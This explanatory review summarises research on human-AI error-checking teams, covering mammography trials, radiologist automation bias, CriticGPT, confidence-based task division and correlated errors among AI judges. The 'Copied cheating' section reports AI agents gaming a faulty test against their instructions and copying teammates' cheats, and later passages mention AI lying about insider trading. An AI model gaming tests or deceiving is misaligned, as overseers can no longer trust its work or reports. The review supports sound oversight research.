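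A human-AI pair can do worse than its better member even when the AI helps the human. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help, a gain of 14 points. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so the pair scored four points below the AI. People would also score 69% if they followed the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and used their own judgment on the rest.

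The same researchers ran a bird identification task in which people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have given people a score between 73% and 81%, so they must have had some idea of when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

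In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and so could reject a correct answer from the AI.

MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports results suggesting that either humans or AI alone would have been more effective than the two combined. That is useful advice only if an organisation knows in advance which is better and is free to choose it. If the law requires a person to approve each decision, the organisation can't use AI alone, so the comparison between the combination and the human alone matters more.

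The averages are also only a rough guide to error checking. About 85% of the effect sizes come from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and results differed far more between experiments than chance would explain. Many experiments scored overall accuracy, which can rise while the catch rate falls. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025), students became 4.4 points more accurate overall after seeing an AI's output, but 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease.

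### Learning when to trust the AI

In the meta-analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence did not significantly change how pairs performed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was right. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case.

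Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 370 effect sizes. Positive figures mean that the pair beat its better member:

| Experimental conditions | Effect sizes | Estimate (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| With AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

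Only the last estimate is clearly different from zero. When people had explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94.

No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the pattern held, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences. Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations, which supplied about three-quarters of the effect sizes with feedback.

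Still, explanations and feedback might plausibly work together. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose an AI reviewer often approves code on the grounds that another part of the program has already checked the input. A human who is told the right answer after each review may learn that this reason is unreliable and start verifying it, while a human without feedback may find it persuasive.

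Unlike the feedback that stopped the Berlin pairs from loafing, outcome feedback may teach people when to trust the AI, but it requires someone to know the right answer soon after each case. For example, a reviewer learns little from a bug that customers report six months later.

Training on old code changes could provide quick answers because their bugs are already known. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, feedback after every image made people less willing to report one. A team might avoid this problem by making bugs common in the training set.

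### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that an AI can raise a catch rate comes from breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with an AI.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The AI also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall the women for further tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

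The AI marked suspicious areas on scans with a risk score of 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start but saw the marks only after reading the scan themselves.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the catch rates after two years of follow-up. The table combines their results with the earlier ones:

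| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI replaced the second radiologist for more than nine in ten scans. The catch rate still rose by almost seven percentage points, false alarms hardly changed, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. This is more impressive than an improvement over one unaided radiologist, because the comparison group used two.

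### What the higher catch rate means

The misses in the catch rate are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, so the catch rates are 338/(338 + 82), or about 80%, and 262/(262 + 93), or about 74%.

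These sums give 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard-reading group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 65. The most likely explanation is that standard reading missed some cancers that had not yet caused symptoms two years later. If so, its true catch rate was below 73.8%, and the AI's advantage was larger than it appears.

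The benefit to patients, however, may be smaller than one would expect from the catch rates, because some slow-growing cancers would never have caused harm. The extra catches included 53 invasive cancers, and screening with the AI found no more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But the rate of interval cancers, the misses known to have mattered, was only 12% lower with the AI, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise.

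### Why sorting the scans helped

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported results for the first 80,033 women, which show how well the AI concentrated the cancers:

| AI risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
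| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the scans contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. The second radiologist therefore spent most of their time on scans where a second reading was likely to matter.

The researchers also hoped to benefit from the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists who knew a scan was high-risk to miss fewer cancers, and those who knew it was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms. The danger is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who expects to find nothing. Lång and colleagues could not yet say how many cancers radiologists had missed in that group.

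Radiologists often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans had the highest-risk flag, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had always followed the flag, there would have been far more false alarms.

The radiologists may also have become better at using the AI. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers per woman than standard reading among the first 80,000 women, but 29% more in the whole trial. If the early counts have not changed, it found about 57% more among the remaining 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists gained experience and trust as follow-up tests showed which of the recalled women had cancer. That would be real-world outcome feedback, though only for women they had recalled. Chance could also explain why the difference grew.

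The trial can't show how large the process loss was, because nobody measured how many cancers the AI would have caught alone, or how many would appear on a merged list of the AI's and the radiologists' separate findings. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting scans from that of marking suspicious areas. Radiologists knew which scans came with AI, since they rolled a die before each session to choose a group, and they may have read more carefully in one group than in the other.

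The trial used one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single unit. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show the AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. A hospital that copies the arrangement should therefore keep measuring its catch rate after the first year or two.

### Why other radiologists gained nothing

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI assistance did not improve the performance of 227 radiologists on average. They did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent but worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

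Treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence can produce this kind of loss. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The AI's estimate from the same X-ray is 40%. If both estimates rest on the same shadow, the AI's adds little information, and the radiologist should barely change the original estimate.

A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent counts the shadow twice. The AI's 40% corresponds to odds of 2 to 3, which is six times the starting odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 3 to 7 by six gives 18 to 7, or a 72% chance of disease. In practice, radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which reduces the effect of the double counting. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, this radiologist would estimate about a 43% chance.

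Given one X-ray with a disease and one without, the study's AI would rate the diseased one as more likely to have it 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's separate judgment would do so 88% of the time. The radiologists' judgment could therefore improve on the AI's predictions, but they lost this gain when they combined the two themselves. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

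Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. They based this on calculations from the experiment's data, and the experiment did not test dividing cases this way. The Swedish trial used a related approach. The AI's score determined how much human attention each scan received, but at least one radiologist read every scan.

### When the AI is wrong

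Average results can also hide how people perform on the cases an AI gets wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 experiment on lung cancer detection, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal chest X-rays without AI. When an AI wrongly reported that nothing was there, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the experiment presented the AI's results. False alarms from the AI raised the radiologists' false positive rate from 51.4% to at least 80.5%.

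These figures show how an AI could lower the overall catch rate. Suppose radiologists miss 2.7% of cancers when working alone, and none of the cancers that an AI correctly flags. If the AI misses a share m of cancers, the radiologists using it miss between 20.7% × m and 33.0% × m of all cancers. They would do worse with the AI than without it once m exceeded about 8% to 13%. But these radiologists had little to gain from an AI, because they already caught 97% of the abnormal scans by also flagging half of the normal ones. Radiologists in a screening programme can't flag that many normal scans, and they miss more cancers, so an AI has more room to help them.

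The radiography study found much less harm from wrong advice. Participants interpreted each image before they saw the AI's output. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong on nearly three-quarters of the images to lower overall accuracy. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so their break-even point was an AI error rate of about 58%.

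Making a judgment first may have protected both the participants and the Swedish radiologists, who read each scan before turning on the marks. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

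| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. The system was also fake, and it was wrong unusually often after a perfect start.

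Wrong AI advice can do harm even when a person has judged the case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* (2026), radiology residents received wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases where they had rated the image correctly, they chose a treatment plan that followed the wrong estimate. A software reviewer could notice a bug but approve the change because the AI rated it low-risk. A test that measures only whether people notice errors would not detect this loss.

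### Task, training and workflow

The Swedish trial and the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues both gave radiologists a capable AI, but they had little else in common:

| | Swedish trial | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find breast cancer, present in fewer than 1% of women | Estimate the chance of several conditions from chest X-rays |
| Standard for the right answer | Tissue samples and later diagnoses | Combined judgment of five specialists |
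| What the AI provided | A risk score, then marks after the first reading | A probability for each condition |
| Preparation | Up to 20 months of regular use, with test results for recalled women | Instructions and 50 examples of the AI's output |
| Role of the AI | Decided how many people read each scan, and advised them | Advised one person |
| Comparison | Two radiologists | One radiologist |

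The effect of adding AI may depend most on the AI's role. Agarwal and colleagues tested only the AI's advice to radiologists, whereas the Swedish programme also used AI to decide which scans got a second reader. Sending second readers to the right scans could raise the catch rate even if no individual radiologist used the AI's advice especially well.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* distinguishes AI used for sorting from AI used as an assistant. Sorting can change how readily radiologists report a cancer, because they know whether cancer is likely. An assistant that advises them before they decide influences each judgment more directly, including when its advice is wrong.

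Practice may also have helped, especially since the difference between the Swedish groups seemed to grow. Reading the scans before seeing the AI's output is a less convincing explanation on its own. In one part of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI before judging the same patients with it, and the overall pattern of results was similar across the experiment's designs. However, those radiologists finished all 50 patients before seeing any predictions, while the Swedish radiologists turned on the AI's marks straight after reading each scan.

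A software company could copy the sorting by having an AI score every change for risk and assigning a second human reviewer to the riskiest 10%. The Swedish result would apply only if the AI's scores separated dangerous changes from safe ones about as well as the Swedish study's AI separated scans. The company could test this on old changes whose bugs are known. If many of the serious bugs were in changes with low scores, removing the second reviewer from those changes would be risky.

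### When a "team" is one person with one tool

General claims about human-AI teams often combine studies of very different arrangements. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the full text of 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work. Of these, 27 studied one person working with one AI, and 23 studied several people working as peers with an AI. The others covered arrangements such as classrooms and clinical workflows, reviewed earlier research, or did not make the arrangement clear.

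Terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" did not reliably distinguish papers on pairs from papers on larger teams. They described outcomes in 14 of the 27 papers on pairs and 20 of the 23 on groups of people. In one paper on "human-AI collaboration", doctors reviewed videos with an AI's help. In another, physicians and nurses cared for simulated intensive-care patients in teams of four with an AI. Only the second study can show whether a nurse speaks up when a doctor accepts the AI's mistake.

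Shi and colleagues deliberately chose a varied set of papers, so these counts don't show how common each arrangement is in the field. The counts also show how easily a review could mix the arrangements up. Based on titles, abstracts and other records, 74 of the papers looked like relevant experiments or field studies, but the researchers found that 36 of these were not when they read them in full.

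Studies of one person working with an AI are useful evidence, since the two can form an oversight team. These studies can show whether the person relies too much on the AI or ignores its correct warnings, but not whether two human reviewers each leave a check to the other or whether an AI's report makes both miss the same bug. In many of them, the AI also only advises one decision-maker and doesn't share responsibility for the result as a checker. Their average result is therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens when a company adds an AI to an existing pair of reviewers.

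Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, so readers may not be able to tell how team members could influence each other.

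## AI critics, human reviewers and errors they share

In code review, unlike in radiology, an AI may have produced the material that the human and the AI are checking. The AI checker may then miss the same mistakes that the AI author missed. Evidence on this comes partly from people working with AI and partly from AI systems alone.

### How a critic model works

A critic model is a language model that looks for faults in another model's output. It reads the original request and the answer, quotes each passage that seems wrong and explains why. A person then decides which comments to keep.

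*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. This was easier because they knew what the critiques should have found. OpenAI trained another model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

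A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. OpenAI could adjust this balance in its critic model, CriticGPT, without retraining it. CriticGPT wrote 28 versions of each critique, and software chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it quoted. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also reported more that did not exist.

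### Fewer false alarms but no more bugs

The human reviewers in OpenAI's study had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did.

To test human reviewers working with CriticGPT, OpenAI gave them its comments as an editable draft. Other contractors then judged the critiques without knowing who had written them. The code in this test contained naturally occurring ChatGPT bugs that a person had already noticed.

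| Reviewer | Critiques that missed no serious problem | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Human with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Reviewers working with CriticGPT did better than reviewers alone but caught no more bugs than CriticGPT alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in the studies they pooled. Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they mainly removed false alarms. If they had first reviewed the code without CriticGPT, they might have found bugs that it missed, but merging the two lists would have kept every false alarm.

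CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Reviewers may also have believed its critiques too readily.

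Critics helped much less with harder code. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and an early critic made no significant difference. These critics were GPT-4-family models, and current models would probably find many more bugs.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Another approach is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by its model Gemini. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate.

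An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave its most common verdict. Humans took over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or less. Several people judged each sentence, and their most common verdict counted as the human verdict.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
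|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Divided between AI and humans | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Divided, with humans seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Dividing the work helped because the people were better than the AI on the sentences they received, even though they were worse overall. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, which probably exaggerates the gain a little, but a range of other cut-offs also helped.

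This arrangement gives up redundancy, because nobody checks the AI's confident verdicts. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 that people saw. The other 125 were confident mistakes, so the combined accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5% even if the humans had been perfect.

### Help that leads people to over-rely

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work on low-confidence sentences. A separate group of about 70 people used each version, and another group worked without help. The unaided group was right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% of the time when the AI was wrong.

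| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Arguments for two opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |

Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. Seeing the verdict alone did not significantly increase people's errors.

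Practice may explain part of the apparent benefit of quotations. The 91.3% in the earlier table came from a later group that could include people from previous rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a final round with more practised people, individual accuracy without help on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Dividing the work without giving the humans any help gave 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them worse than no help. A company that tests its review tool only on new staff might choose one that harms their work once they have more practice.

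### When models make the same mistakes

If human reviewers add so little to a good AI critic, a company might prefer a second AI, but the two models may miss the same errors. Most measurements of this overlap come from AI systems answering multiple-choice questions.

Models that are wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of the extra agreement may not come from anything the models have in common, because some wrong answers are probably more tempting to anyone.

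More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. When an AI checks another model's answer against its own and both are wrong in the same way, it approves the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

These agreement rates can't go into the correlation formula, because they don't include how often both models are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a broader measure that covers all the answers:

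similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each model assigns to each option and averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

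Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are certain of every answer. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong answer by chance in a third of those cases. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

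Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the larger Llama model 51%.

Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even though each was compared only with models from other developers. Harder questions did not seem to explain much of this similarity. The models are now old, so the trend may have changed, but it suggests that buying a second checker from another company is not enough to make its errors independent of the first checker's.

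### Copied cheating

AI agents can also pick up faults from each other as they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the test or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

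The 94% figure comes from agents that were writing code, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers copy each other's approvals. To test for copying, researchers would have to show some AI reviewers an earlier reviewer's approval and hide it from others. In the one experiment that included an AI reviewer, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, a catch rate of over 99%, though for a single kind of fault.

Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat, although nearly all of the cheats were labelled "rejected" in the record. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, so the team needs to hide rejected work from them or explain what is wrong with it. In another experiment, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 out of 84 when a teammate's warning named the faulty test and the rule. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise found that adding reviewers did not reliably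 make AI teams safer.

### What a human adds to a second model

The case for mixed teams is that people and models may miss different things. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions about AI oversight, such as whether an AI is lying or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the questions, as did 416 people. Three people answered each question without help, and the study used their most common answer as the human answer.

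On the questions set aside for testing, Sonnet was right 67.0% of the time, Gemini 64.9% and the humans 64.6%. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for the two models but 0.41 for a human-model pair. For Sonnet and the humans, the correlation formula gives

probability that both are wrong = 0.330 × 0.354 + 0.41 × √(0.330 × 0.670 × 0.354 × 0.646) ≈ 0.21

Sonnet, the humans or both are right on 79% of questions, 12 points more than Sonnet alone. For Sonnet and Gemini, the figure is 75%, a gain of eight points, and it would be 88% if their errors were independent. The humans add more than Gemini even though they are slightly less accurate.

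Suppose the same correlations held for checkers who each catch 80% of errors:

| Checkers | Errors caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| Two with independent misses | 96% |
| One human and one model | 89% |
| Two models | 86% |
| Three models | 89% |
| Five models | 92% |

(The last two rows assume that some errors are harder than others for every model, with difficulty following a beta distribution, a common choice in statistics.)

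In this example, adding a human to one model helps about as much as adding two more models. But the correlations were measured on question answering and might differ for finding bugs. The researchers also chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, which left more room for people to help. Each "human" answer combined the answers of three paid online participants, who may miss different things than an expert would.

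The humans and Sonnet also made different kinds of mistakes. In one group of robot tasks, the humans refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that the humans accepted. Part of the humans' advantage came from greater caution, since they also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one safe instruction that they accepted.

In a test of whether an AI was lying about insider trading, the models flagged messages as lies more readily than the humans did. Sonnet caught every lie the humans caught, plus four they missed. But it also flagged 31 honest messages that the humans cleared, while the humans flagged two that Sonnet cleared.

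*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment that found other differences. People were better at spotting manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, and the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

### How help can remove the human's advantage

Human errors may stop differing from the AI's once the AI helps. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, some people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked through questions that Gemini had split into parts, usually with Gemini's answers already filled in.

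| | No help | Sonnet's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Human accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Correlation between human and Sonnet errors | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Questions that the humans or Sonnet got right | 78% | 72% |

(The correlations and the 72% follow from the published percentages for all 3,957 questions.)

Overall accuracy hardly changed with Sonnet's help, but the errors of people who had that help resembled Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's errors did. If the help caused this similarity, it is a process loss. It is unclear whether people were assigned to groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. With Gemini's help, accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people were again much less likely to be right when the model was wrong.

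In one task, which measured the catch rate directly, people judged detailed plans for the robot. Unaided, they caught 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. They also raised fewer false alarms with help, so it seems to have made them less cautious as well as less accurate on the unsafe plans.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model had low confidence, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model was right, but 5.3 points and not statistically significant when it was wrong.

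Splitting a task into parts can hide what people are supposed to check. When GPT-5-mini divided up conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone, its questions covered the topic, such as gardening, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This kind of help did not improve people's accuracy at detecting deception.

### Finding the cases where the human is right

Dividing work by confidence has also done less well in these later experiments. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for people. Dividing the questions between them raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of dividing the work, but even the best rule for each combination of task, confidence measure and partners scored on average 0.3 points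 below the better of human or AI.

DeepMind's fact-checker was usually less confident when it was wrong, but on the deception tasks used by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in 39 cases where the humans rightly judged a robot task unsafe. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in each case, so a rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer.

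An error-checking team can avoid this problem by acting whenever either the human or the AI flags something. In the group of robot tasks described earlier, this rule would have stopped 48 more unsafe tasks than Sonnet alone did, but it would also have blocked 15 more safe ones.
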